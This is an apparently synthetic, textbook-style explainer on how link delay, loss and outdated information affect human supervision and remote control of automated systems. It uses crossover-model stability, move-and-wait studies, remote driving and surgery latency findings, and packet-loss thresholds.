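# Communication between automated systems and their human operators: delay, link loss and design responses

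## The parts of the loop and what a link must deliver

An automated system is a machine or program that does part of its work without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, robotaxis, planetary rovers, underwater robots, some weapons and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer). Most of these systems still have a human operator, who often controls them over a communication link from a distance that can range from a street away to another planet. The operator can supervise the system only if information from it and commands to it both arrive in time.

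The path from machine to operator is the downlink, and the path from operator to machine is the uplink. Aviation engineers call the pair the C2 link, for command and control. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of international standards from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes this link as a logical connection, regardless of the hardware used. The standards cover remotely piloted aircraft and become applicable in November 2026. The link carries the remote pilot's control movements to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back to the pilot. The two directions can fail separately. If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch an accident but can't prevent it. An operator who loses only the downlink can still send commands, but has to choose them without seeing what the machine is doing.

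### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a delivery robot meets a blocked pavement and needs a remote operator's permission to go round by the road. Its cameras and range sensors record the scene. If a parked van hides a cyclist from these sensors, no later step can recover the missing information.

Next, software on the robot selects what to send, because a link can rarely carry everything the sensors produce. It compresses the video, perhaps crops it, and attaches a request for help. Cropping may remove a detail the operator needs. Worse, the software may misclassify a situation that needs help as routine and send no request. The operator can't easily catch that error, because the robot also sends no request when nothing is wrong. If the robot does send a request, the message crosses the downlink, where it can be delayed, damaged or lost.

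The request then appears on a screen, and the operator has to notice it, understand it and decide. Even when the link works perfectly, the operator may miss the message because they are watching another robot's video or have already dismissed many false alarms that day. The network's statistics will still count that message as delivered. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and a person in such a job easily loses track of what the machine is doing. The operator can also misjudge the situation if the video is delayed, since the road may have changed in the three seconds before the picture arrives.

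The answer now travels back over the uplink. Before accepting it, the robot must check that the command comes from an authorised station, is still current and can be carried out in the robot's present state. This check can fail by rejecting a valid command or by accepting a forged or outdated one. An accepted command also takes time to have its effect. For example, a robot rolls on briefly after its brakes engage. The operator learns of the effect only through another message on the downlink, and until that message arrives, the operator knows only that the command was sent.

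The standards address both technical and human failure. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American military, lists communications degradation, jamming, human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure. ICAO distinguishes between the quality of service that the operating company requires, the quality that the link provider delivers, and the quality that the remote pilot believes they have experienced. The last two can differ, so the pilot must have a real-time indication of the delivered quality and an alert when transmission or reception stops. The monitoring system must also raise an alert when it fails itself, because the absence of an alarm could otherwise be mistaken for a healthy link.

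### Remote control, approval and supervision

How much of this exchange has to work, and how often, depends on the job that the designers have given the human.

In remote control, the operator controls every movement, as with a toy car. The link must work continuously in both directions and keep up with the task, because even a short gap leaves the machine without guidance.

With a **human in the loop**, the machine may do much by itself, but it may not take a given action until a human has commanded or approved it. The delivery robot above, for example, can manage without the link for most of its route, but at the kerb it needs the link to carry both its request and the human's answer.

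With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene or veto. The uplink may stay idle for hours, but the downlink has to keep showing the human what is happening, because no request will prompt them to look. When something goes wrong, the command has to arrive within the veto window, which runs from the first sign of a wrong action until nobody can undo it.

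People use these phrases loosely. In *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025) reserve "human in the loop" for continuous and direct human input, called remote control above. In debates about weapons, the phrase usually means human approval, which many people believe American policy requires. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), quoted an army colonel working on counter-drone weapons who believed this. Allen replied that there was no such requirement and that the phrase did not appear in the department's policy. Horowitz was still correcting the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), after the policy was revised in 2023.

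The U.S. Department of Defense uses categories that only roughly match in-the-loop and on-the-loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, but its design must let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, for which the human decision comes before launch and no link is needed afterwards, so the operator may have no way to withdraw approval.

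Approval and veto differ most in the **default on silence**, which is what the machine does if no message from the operator arrives in the allowed time. Silence blocks an action that needs approval, but lets it proceed if the operator holds only a veto. Suppose the robot's designers replace its request for approval with an announcement that it will enter the road in five seconds unless someone objects. If the operator presses "stop" and the uplink drops the message, the robot rolls into traffic. Under the approval rule, a lost message would have left it standing on the pavement, in people's way. By setting the default, the designers choose which error a lost message causes. Standing still can also be dangerous, for example when a car waits for permission in a live lane.

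Silence is also ambiguous under the veto rule. The operator may have watched and agreed, looked away, or pressed "stop" to no effect, and the machine receives no message in any of these cases. A separate check of the link cannot show whether the operator is watching, but it can detect a failed link, and designers can write a different rule for that case. A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive, since replaced, set such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon was not to select and engage new targets by itself. Such a rule needs a time threshold because every link has brief gaps. ICAO calls this threshold the lost C2 link decision time. A shorter gap counts as an interruption, while a longer one puts the aircraft into the lost link state.

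Approval and supervision both require a machine that can do useful work between messages. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of MIT described how to build one in IEEE Spectrum (1967), with mechanical arms on the Moon in mind. Operators working with a delay tended to make a move and then wait one full loop delay to see the result, so the time for a job grew roughly in line with the delay. They thought the average delay of 2.6 seconds for the Moon might be tolerable, but the minimum of 188 seconds for Mars certainly would not be. They proposed what they called supervisory control, in which a computer at the far end closes the fast control loop there while the human sets goals, monitors and occasionally steps in. *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969) continued the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978)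 extended it to undersea machines and considered how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation.

### The measures of link quality

"The connection is good" can mean several different things, and a link can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time a message takes one way | The pause before a television guest on a satellite line reacts to a question |
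| Jitter | Variation in latency from one message to the next | Buses that come every ten minutes on average, but after three minutes and then after seventeen |
| Packet loss | The share of messages that never arrive, or arrive too late to use | Missing syllables in a mobile call; a birthday card that comes a week late |
| Availability | The chance that the link works when someone needs it | Picking up a telephone and hearing a dial tone |
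| Continuity | The chance that an exchange, once begun, reaches its end without interruption | Finishing the call before the line drops |
| Integrity | Trust that a message arrives complete and unaltered | An order for fifteen chairs that reaches the supplier as fifty |

Round-trip delay is the combined latency of both directions. It excludes the operator's reaction time, which adds further delay. EASA's *RPAS Command and Control (C2) Datalink* (2016), a special condition from the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls for a drone's link to be specified by latency, availability, message error rate, range and throughput (the data carried per second, which matters most for video).

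Availability and continuity are easy to confuse, and a small model from Pang and colleagues separates them. The link switches between an "on" state and an "off" state at random. A working link fails at the rate λ_off, and a failed link recovers at the rate λ_on, with exponentially distributed waiting times. In the long run the availability is

A = λ_on / (λ_on + λ_off) = mean time on / (mean time on + mean time off),

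and the probability that a link which is on now stays on for an exchange of length τ is

C = e^(−λ_off · τ).

Two links can both be available 99 per cent of the time but differ in continuity. Suppose the first runs for 99 minutes on average and then drops out for one minute, while the second runs for 99 seconds and drops out for one second. For a ten-second exchange, the continuity of the first is about 0.998 and that of the second about 0.90, so the second cuts off about one exchange in ten. The second may still be better for a machine that can coast for a few seconds, because its gaps last a second on average rather than a minute.

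Pang and colleagues also combine these quantities into one number, communicability, which is the probability that a message begun at a random moment gets through, given its length τ and the latency ε. Their formula, A · e^(−(1−A)(τ+ε)), uses 1 − A in place of the failure rate λ_off, which is exact only if the failure and recovery rates add up to one per unit of time. In the example, they nearly do for the first link if time is measured in minutes, and for the second if it is measured in seconds. Keeping λ_off in the formula would be better for comparing links with different patterns of outage.

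This model does not cover integrity. When a command is late or missing, the machine at least keeps to its default for when it receives nothing, but a corrupted command that passes the machine's checks makes it do something that nobody ordered.

### Adding the times, multiplying the chances

The total response time of an exchange is the sum of its steps:

T = t_sense + t_select + t_downlink + t_notice + t_decide + t_uplink + t_accept + t_effect.

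Here t_decide includes the time to understand the message and enter the command. The human can affect the outcome only if T is shorter than the time the situation allows. This must hold in slow cases, not just on average, because the slow cases cause harm.

In many exchanges, very little of T comes from the radio. Pang and colleagues cite figures for spoken exchanges between air traffic controllers and pilots: controllers speak for 3.8 seconds on average and pilots for 2.6, with about one second for reaction, which makes 7.4 seconds in total. The maximum technical latencies they cite for the voice path (100 milliseconds from controller to ground station, 50 to activate the radio, 2 through the air) add up to about 0.15 seconds, so a faster radio would hardly help. ICAO's strictest communication class allows ten seconds for the whole transaction, which leaves no time to repeat a message. Link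 delay matters more in remote control, because the operator reacts continuously and every tenth of a second on the link delays each correction.

Reliability multiplies where time adds. Say the request reaches the operator with probability 0.99, the operator answers in time with probability 0.95, and the command reaches the machine with probability 0.99. The exchange then succeeds with probability

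0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93,

so about seven exchanges in a hundred fail, although no single part looks bad. Perfect links in both directions would raise the result only to 0.95. Bringing the operator up to 0.99 and leaving the links alone would raise it to 0.97. What the seven failures cost depends again on the default on silence. With a required approval they are seven actions that the machine does not take. With a veto they are seven actions that go ahead although a human would have stopped them.

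The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they are not, because some failures affect several parts at once. The product can therefore be too low or too high. If the same outages take out both uplink and downlink, the two work together 99 per cent of the time instead of 98, and a single exchange succeeds slightly more often than the product indicates. But a late request leaves the operator less time, so the 0.95 drops when the downlink is slow. Independence matters most when designers count on a second attempt. If failures are independent, at least one of two tries succeeds with probability 0.995, but if the outage that blocked the first message is still going on, the second try adds nothing. Similarly, Pang and colleagues note that the value of a backup radio depends on how often a common cause knocks out both channels.

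## How delay degrades remote control

Delay can make a machine almost impossible to steer, even when the link delivers every message. If the delay is long enough, the operator's corrections push the machine off course.

An operator steering a car from a distant office sees that it is half a metre to the left of the centre of its lane, and steers right. At first the picture doesn't change, because the command takes time to reach the car and the video takes time to come back, so the operator keeps steering right. By the time the screen shows the car in the centre, the real car is well to the right. The operator steers left, again too late, and the car swings back past the centre. If the operator reacts strongly enough, each swing is larger than the one before.

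### The crossover model

Duane McRuer, an American aerospace engineer, proposed the standard mathematical description of a person correcting an error by hand. Jackson explains in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* that it consists of a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. The gain is how strongly the person responds to a given error. The integration means that steering sets how fast the error shrinks, rather than removing it at once. The delay is the time between a change in the error and the first effect of the response. It includes the operator's reaction time and, in remote control, the link delay in both directions.

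These elements describe the operator and the machine together. People handle a sluggish machine differently from a nimble one, and they tend to adapt so that the combination behaves in much the same way. In symbols,

de/dt = −ω · e(t − T),

where e is the error, T is the total delay and ω is the crossover frequency, in radians per second. With ω = 2, for example, the car moves sideways at two centimetres per second for every centimetre of error that existed T seconds ago. A larger ω means a more forceful operator.

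To see when the corrections start to do harm, consider a regular side-to-side swing of frequency f. The loop multiplies the size of the swing by ω/f, so it amplifies slow swings and weakens fast ones. At f = ω the size stays the same, which is where the word "crossover" comes from. The correction also arrives late, by a quarter of a cycle (π/2 radians) because of the integration and by a further fT because of the delay. A correction that arrives half a cycle late (π radians) pushes the car in the direction in which it is already swinging. The phase margin is the distance from that point, measured at the crossover frequency:

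phase margin = π − (π/2 + ωT) = π/2 − ωT.

The swings die out only if this margin is positive, so ωT must stay below π/2, or about 1.57.

Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as the typical delay of a human pilot. For a driver in the car with a 0.25-second delay, the limit is ω = 1.57 / 0.25, or about 6.3 radians per second. A link with a 0.5-second round-trip delay raises the total delay T to 0.75 seconds and cuts the limit to about 2.1 radians per second, so the remote operator has to respond about three times more gently. At the limit, one full swing takes four times the total delay, or one second for the driver in the car and three seconds for the remote operator.

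Suppose the car starts half a metre off centre and the operator responds with ω = 2. With a total delay of 0.25 seconds, the equation gives an overshoot of about two centimetres. With a delay of 0.75 seconds, the overshoot is half a metre, and the car goes on swinging for a long time because 2 is only just below the limit. Halving ω to 1 reduces the overshoot to about 13 centimetres. Overshoot disappears only when ωT falls below about 0.37, which for this delay means an ω of about 0.5. An operator who responds this gently corrects errors slowly, so a gust of wind pushes the car further off course and it takes longer to return.

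The model is limited to compensatory tracking, in which the operator reacts to an error and can't anticipate it. A driver who sees a bend coming can make up for some of the delay by starting to turn early, but can't do this for a gust or a skid. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* lists two features of human control that automatic control lacks: a substantial and varying delay, and a tendency to adjust the response as people trade performance against mental effort. So 6.3 and 2.1 are rough ceilings, and a tired operator may lose control below them.

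Gentle responses are too slow for some tasks. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), an early NASA report on remote control over long distances, people tracked a moving target whose fastest component completed 16 cycles a minute, or about 1.7 radians per second. Someone who only reacted to errors would need a crossover frequency above 1.7 radians per second to keep up with that component, which is impossible under the formula once the total delay exceeds about 0.9 seconds. Seeing where the target is heading can help, as seeing a bend ahead helps the driver.

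Speed has a similar effect. The faster a car travels, the more quickly a given turn of the wheel moves it sideways. A turn of the wheel that is gentle at 20 km/h can be violent at 80 km/h, so a remote driver can soften the car's response by slowing down.

### Moving and waiting

If the machine can safely stand still, the operator can also deal with delay by not correcting continuously. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, who proposed supervisory control a few years later, studied such a case in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963). Participants had to grasp a small block with a remote gripper that moved in two directions, under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the gripper clearly but not the control in their own hand.

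The participants took longer as the delay grew because they paused after each move until they saw its result. This is now called the **move-and-wait strategy**. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, gave people simple and complex tasks and found that most adopted the strategy spontaneously. Each move is "open-loop", meaning that the operator doesn't correct it while it is under way. The swings described above can't build up, because the operator waits for an up-to-date picture before acting again.

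The operator pays for this in time, and the amount is easy to calculate:

t = t₀ + N · (t_d + t_r).

Here t₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of open-loop moves, t_d is the round-trip delay and t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Researchers can measure t₀ and N in trials without delay and use them to predict how long a job on the Moon will take. Ferrell found that N grew linearly with an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the distance to be moved divided by the error permitted at the end. Halving the permitted error therefore adds the same number of waits at any distance.

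Suppose a job takes ten seconds without delay and needs eight moves. With Ferrell and Sheridan's average Moon delay of 2.6 seconds, it takes 10 + 8 × 2.8, or about 32 seconds. Their minimum of 188 seconds for Mars matches a signal's one-way trip when the planet is closest. The round-trip delay is therefore about 376 seconds, and the job takes about 50 minutes. The operator may be just as accurate with the delay as without it. In a simulated alignment task for work in space, with delays of up to two seconds, completion time also rose linearly with delay while accuracy stayed the same.

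In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), Sheridan's student James Black tested whether these results held for a more lifelike machine. Ferrell had used a rudimentary gripper, whereas Black used a mechanical arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand in six degrees of freedom. Black threaded a single video tape through two recorders, so that the first recorded the camera image and the second played it back 3.5 seconds later. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Each task had an easy and a difficult version. After four and a half hours of practice each, the students completed 360 trials in total, half with the delay and half without.

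All three students moved and then waited, though nobody had told them how to cope with the delay. Their average completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. Delay lengthened the final positioning more than the reaching or carrying, because precise work needs many small moves, each followed by a wait. A designer who wants to save time on a delayed link could therefore start by making the last few centimetres easier, for example with a guide that lets the peg slide into the hole.

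Black also noticed a problem that the formula leaves out. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds while they waited, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil a careful alignment. He recommended a lock or brake to hold the position. Without force feedback, students sometimes pressed the gripper into the table until it could no longer move sideways. They then lost several rounds of moving and waiting before they understood why, and the formula reflects such mistakes only as a larger N.

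An operator can wait out a delay only if nothing important changes in the meantime. This is true for a robot arm beside a fixed block but not for a car in moving traffic, and slow ground robots fall in between. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) discusses an experiment by Scholcover and Gillan in which the time people needed to steer a simple robot through a complex tracking task also increased linearly with the delay. If such a robot can slow down or stop without harm, the operator can wait and simply take longer to finish, as Black's students did.

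### The 300-millisecond figure in remote driving

Engineers who discuss remote driving often cite 300 milliseconds of latency as a limit. The figure comes from *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), which reports a simulator experiment with 28 participants. The experiment tested how latency affected driving performance and perceived workload in several scenarios. Latency made the driving worse, and about 300 milliseconds was enough to impair it. Participants' own ratings also became less favourable with latency, and their confidence in remote driving declined during the study.

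This result supports less than is often claimed. Driving was already measurably worse at 300 milliseconds, so the result doesn't establish that slightly shorter delays are safe. Driving may also remain possible above 300 milliseconds, since even impaired driving can be adequate on an empty road at low speed. And a simulator can show that people steer less well, but not how often they would crash on a real street, where mistakes have worse consequences and drivers may be more careful.

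Any such limit on delay has to account for speed, because a faster vehicle travels farther during the same delay. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, so in 300 milliseconds it travels 4.2 metres, about its own length.

| Speed | Distance in 150 ms | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h (walking pace) | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 m | 2.5 m | 4.2 m |
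| 50 km/h | 2.1 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.2 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |

If the whole delay is in the video, the operator at 50 km/h sees the car 4.2 metres behind its real position. If the delay is split between video and commands, the picture is more recent but the command takes effect later, so the car still travels 4.2 metres during the total delay. An operator reaction time of 0.25 seconds adds another 3.5 metres.

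When a remote driver brakes for an obstacle, the delay adds to the stopping distance once, and a larger gap to the car in front can make up for it. A larger gap helps less with lane keeping, because every steering correction is delayed and the car's swings from side to side can build up even on an empty road. An experiment that measures only stopping distances may therefore not show how delay makes steering fail.

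### When software does the steering

Khalil and Kwon (2026) recorded such failures in detail in a simulator study, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*. They used software instead of a human driver to remove the variation in human reactions. A simulated car sent video to a remote program, which found the lane markings, calculated a steering command and sent it back. The delayed camera image was the program's only information about the car's position. The car had a target speed of 30 km/h on routes with straights, right-angle turns and long curves. Khalil and Kwon ran 180 trials, 30 for each of six combinations of delay.

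Even without added delay, the video took a median of 62 milliseconds and the commands took 8 to 10. The table shows the measured medians and the average sideways error that the car stayed within 95 per cent of the time.

| Video delay | Command delay | Runs completed | Sideways error (95th percentile, completed runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 100% | 2.3 m |
| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 93% | 2.7 m |
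| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 50% | 3.9 m |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 37% | 9.3 m |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% | 4.6 m |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% | 13.2 m |

The car first had trouble in the curves, and at longer delays it swung from side to side, overshot and left its lane. Khalil and Kwon place the sudden collapse in performance between 150 and 225 milliseconds, but the completion rate fell most steeply, from 93 to 50 per cent, between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added delay, or 136 and 211 milliseconds of total video delay. The error is lower in the fifth row than in the fourth only because the worst runs ended in a crash and dropped out of the average, as Khalil and Kwon point out. The completion rate is therefore a better guide than the error.

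The fourth and fifth rows also provide a small test of the crossover model. The total delay is about 295 milliseconds in both, but more of it is on the command side in the fifth. Only the total matters in the model, and the completion rates are close, at 11 runs out of 30 in the fourth row and 9 in the fifth. Khalil and Kwon correctly emphasise that extra command delay worsens performance when the video delay stays the same, but an equal amount of extra video delay appears to do about as much harm. An engineer who can shorten only one direction of the link would therefore gain about as much from either.

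These percentages don't apply to human drivers. The program reacts faster than a person and never gets tired, which should help it. But its settings stayed the same at every delay, whereas a person who notices the car swinging can steer less sharply, slow down or stop. The program was also not especially accurate, with an error of 2.3 metres even at the shortest delay. A better controller might fail only at longer delays. The experiment shows that less than a tenth of a second of extra delay can make a reliable control loop useless, but not at what delay this happens with a human driver. Khalil and Kwon also describe a 2025 experiment on latency in remote driving by Alsolami and colleagues, which used laser sensors instead of a camera. Because both experiments used automated path-following, neither can confirm or correct the figure of 300 milliseconds for humans.

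### Constant and variable delay

Khalil and Kwon kept each delay constant, but delay varies on real mobile networks (jitter). Neumeier and colleagues tested variable latency in their simulator and found that it did not consistently impair driving, though one might expect an unpredictable delay to be worse than a constant one, which people can get used to.

The finding matters for the design of video links because software can convert jitter into constant delay. A jitter buffer holds early frames until the late ones arrive, which makes the picture move smoothly but delays every frame about as much as the slow ones. Suppose a link's round-trip delay is usually 50 milliseconds but sometimes 250. With a human delay of 0.25 seconds, the crossover limit is about 5.2 radians per second at the usual delay. A buffer that evens out the delay at 250 milliseconds keeps the limit at about 3.1. If drivers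 cope with variation as well as the simulator study suggests, they may be better off with an uneven picture that is usually less delayed.

The effect of variable delay depends on how long the slow periods last and when they occur. A single late frame on a straight road does little harm, but half a second of late frames in the middle of a bend could put the car in the next lane. An average over the whole drive would hardly show such a short episode. One experiment in which variation had no consistent effect is not enough to dismiss the problem.

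### Remote surgery

Experience with long-distance surgery shows that the effect of delay depends heavily on the task. In 2001 a team in New York used a robot called ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg, with a delay of 155 milliseconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) describes this operation and several related trials. In one, Marescaux and his co-workers operated from Strasbourg on a pig in Paris while they raised the delay from 20 to 551 milliseconds. The surgeons considered 330 milliseconds the limit of safety. This is close to the figure from remote driving, but it was the surgeons' opinion, without statistics on how their performance changed.

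In Canada, Anvari and co-workers operated on 22 patients at a hospital more than 400 kilometres away, with a delay of 135 to 140 milliseconds. A second surgeon was with the patient. There were no major complications during surgery, and all the patients recovered uneventfully. These operations show that remote surgery can work with a delay of about 150 milliseconds, but they don't show the longest workable delay, because none of them came near it. In exercises beforehand, the Canadian surgeons had sutured and cut with a delay of 500 milliseconds, although they took longer and made more errors.

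Laboratory trials with longer delays have produced conflicting results, perhaps partly because participants improved with practice. Rayman and colleagues gave eight people four exercises with the ZEUS robot and raised the delay step by step from 0 to 600 milliseconds. Task times didn't change significantly, and errors fell until the delay reached 500 milliseconds. The participants were probably still learning, and their progress hid the effect of the delay. When the researchers put the delays in random order, the tasks took longer. Lum and colleagues had only three participants, who moved blocks with a different surgical robot at delays of 0, 250 and 500 milliseconds and took longer at longer delays.

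Korte and colleagues used a general-purpose arm so that their result wouldn't depend on a particular surgical robot, and asked people to guide its tip through eight small gates. After a first round with five participants, twelve others followed a three-dimensional path. The video already lagged by 250 to 500 milliseconds, and the researchers added up to 2.5 seconds of delay. They placed the threshold at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people began to alternate between moving and pausing, which preserved their accuracy but took longer.

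In a further round, the researchers kept participants from pausing freely by giving them 90 seconds for the circuit and signalling, with a beep and on the screen, when they should pass each gate. The error now rose steadily with the delay, and some people couldn't finish in time. The differences across all twelve participants were not statistically significant, so this is a trend rather than a firm result, but it is what one would expect if pausing had protected their accuracy. A surgeon can often pause before the next cut, but a driver in traffic has to keep pace, as these participants did.

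### Is there one safe threshold?

Korte and colleagues note that the limits proposed for remote surgery range from 250 milliseconds to one second, and their own result is above that range. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies define "threshold" differently. For Neumeier and colleagues it was a delay at which performance was measurably worse, for Marescaux's surgeons it was the point where they no longer felt safe, and for Korte and colleagues it was the point where people changed their method. Black's students finished their tasks with a delay of 3.5 seconds, which would have exceeded the threshold under any of these definitions.

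Even with a single definition, the limit would depend on the task. In the crossover model, the longest tolerable link delay is 1.57/ω minus the operator's own delay. If a task requires corrections at ω = 5 and the operator's delay is 0.25 seconds, the link can add only 0.06 seconds before the swings start to grow. At ω = 3 it can add 0.27 seconds, and at ω = 1 about 1.3 seconds. A comfortable limit would be lower in each case. Speed matters in the same way. A car at 10 km/h travels 4.2 metres in 1.5 seconds, while a car at 50 km/h travels that distance in 0.3 seconds.

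Training also shifts the delay limit. Korte and colleagues compared people who had experience with remote control or three-dimensional video games with people who had none. As the delay grew, the experienced group's errors stayed between about 1.0 and 1.15 times their level without added delay, while the novices' errors ranged from 1.1 to 1.35 times that same level. The novices were already less accurate at the start, and a limit derived from skilled operators would be too generous for them. Conversely, a company that trains its remote drivers for months may get acceptable results at a delay that troubled the volunteers in a short simulator study. It would have to show this by testing its own drivers at the speeds and on the roads where they will work, with the delays in random order so that practice doesn't make the longer ones look less harmful.

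## Lost, intermittent and outdated messages

Communication links lose messages as well as delay them, and a lost message causes different problems from a late one. If a position report arrives half a second late but carries the time of measurement, software can use the robot's speed to estimate its current position. If the report never arrives, the software has no new measurement to use. The receiver may not notice the loss unless the machine reports at regular intervals or numbers its messages.

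A late message can also do more harm than a lost one. Suppose an operator tells a delivery robot to cross the road, and the command arrives four seconds late, when a car is approaching. If the command had been lost, the robot would still be on the pavement. When a sender repeats every lost message until it gets through, messages that would have been lost arrive late instead. This works well for sending a file, but when controlling a machine it is often better to give up on the old message and send a new one.

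### Lost reports and lost commands

When a status report is lost, the operator's information is out of date, but the machine can still carry out its last command. The next report corrects the operator's information if it gives the machine's full position. If it gives only the change since the previous report ("moved 10 centimetres forward"), every loss leaves an error that later reports don't remove. When a command is lost, the operator believes the machine has an instruction that it never received.

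*Wireless Human-Machine Collaboration in Industry 5.0* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a machine controlled jointly by a human and an automatic controller, each over separate wireless links. If a sensor report fails to reach the human, the sensors resend it up to a fixed number of times, then replace it with a fresh measurement. Commands are not resent, because a repeated command would arrive after an unpredictable delay and might no longer suit the situation. The automatic controller sends no command in a step in which it received no report, so its loop works only when both the report and the command get through.

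If a human command doesn't arrive, the model treats the human's input as zero for that step. Designers of real machines have to decide how the machine should respond. If a remotely driven car in a bend treats a missing steering command as zero, its wheels straighten and it leaves its lane. If it repeats the last command, it follows the bend but keeps turning after the road straightens. For the accelerator, zero is usually the safer choice. Both rules work only for short gaps, so the car needs an onboard program that can take over during longer ones.

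### Age of information

An operator's information can be outdated because the link is slow, reports were lost or the machine reports too rarely. All three increase the **age of information**, which is the time since the machine generated the newest report the operator has received. Age measures how current the operator's knowledge is at a given moment, whereas latency measures the delay of a single message.

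Suppose a robot reports once a second and each report takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The latest report received is 0.2 seconds old when it arrives, and its age rises steadily to 1.2 seconds, when the next report replaces it. The average age is 0.7 seconds. If one report is lost, the age reaches 2.2 seconds before the next report arrives. A report that arrives after a newer one doesn't reduce the age, and the receiver can usually discard it.

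If the machine reports every T seconds, the latency is d, and each report arrives with probability g regardless of what happened to the others, then

average age = d + T · (1/g − 1/2).

When every report arrives, the average age is d + T/2. When only half arrive, it is d + 3T/2, so losing half the reports adds one reporting interval to the average age. That is one second for a robot that reports once a second, but a millisecond for one that reports a thousand times a second. The effect of a given loss percentage therefore depends on the reporting rate.

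Reporting more often doesn't always give the operator more current information. If the machine produces reports faster than the link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and the operator receives every report late. The sender can avoid this by deleting a waiting report as soon as it has a newer one.

### How many reports must arrive?

How old a report can safely become depends on how fast things change. A ten-minute-old report on a parked robot may be adequate. But Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues showed in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) that, for some machines, a minimum share of reports must arrive.

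Consider a robot that balances on two wheels, and software that estimates how far it is leaning. A leaning robot falls faster the further it leans, so a small error in the estimate grows. Say that the error multiplies by a at each step, and that random pushes add a new error with variance q at each step. (The variance is the average of the squared error.) Let P be the expected variance now. One of two things happens next:

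- With probability g, a report arrives. If it is exact, it removes the old error, and only the latest push remains. The variance is q.
- With probability 1 − g, no report arrives. The old error grows by the factor a, so its variance grows by a², and the push adds q. The variance is a²P + q.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected variance at the next step:

P' = g · q + (1 − g)(a²P + q) = a²(1 − g)P + q.

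If a²(1 − g) is less than 1, the variance settles at q / (1 − a²(1 − g)). Otherwise it grows without limit. The arrival probability must therefore satisfy

g > 1 − 1/a².

This minimum is the critical arrival rate, which is about 0.31 for a = 1.2. The table shows the variance near that value.

| Share of reports that arrive | a²(1 − g) | Long-run variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | q |
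| 80% | 0.29 | 1.4q |
| 50% | 0.72 | 3.6q |
| 35% | 0.94 | 15.6q |
| 30% | 1.01 | no limit |

The estimate worsens slowly at first and then very quickly. The variance at 35 per cent is more than four times as large as at 50 per cent, so an engineer who tested the link only at 50 per cent and found the error acceptable could underestimate how much worse it would be at 35 per cent.

Long gaps cause the sudden change. A gap of n lost reports has a probability of (1 − g)ⁿ, which shrinks with n, but it multiplies the variance by a²ⁿ. Below the critical rate, the variance grows with the length of the gap faster than the probability shrinks. The estimate is still usually good, because most gaps are short, but the rare long gaps make the average variance infinite, and a real robot would fall over during one of them. Staying above the critical rate does not guarantee safety, because it limits only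 the average variance. At g = 0.5, ten reports in a row are lost about once in a thousand tries, and an existing error grows sixfold during that gap.

If a is less than 1, errors shrink by themselves, so losing reports can't make the error grow without limit and there is no threshold. A heavy pendulum, for example, comes to rest after a push even if no one measures its position. With a = 0.8 and no reports at all, the variance settles at q / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8q. Any reports that arrive improve the estimate.

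The same equation describes the robot's lean itself if a remote controller has to keep the robot upright. In each step, the report must reach the controller and a command must come back, so g is the probability that both arrive. If each link independently delivers half its messages, g is 0.25, which is below the threshold even though either link alone would be above it.

More frequent reports lower the threshold because the error has less time to grow between them. An error that grows by a factor of 1.2 in a tenth of a second grows by a factor of only about 1.0018 in a thousandth. Increasing the rate from ten reports a second to a thousand would therefore lower the threshold from about 31 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

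### Why bursts are worse

That last figure is far too optimistic for most real links, because the derivation assumes that reports are lost independently of one another. Losses usually come in bursts, for example when a robot drives behind a building. A half-second outage removes five consecutive reports at ten reports a second and 500 at a thousand a second, but the operator goes without information for the same half second in both cases.

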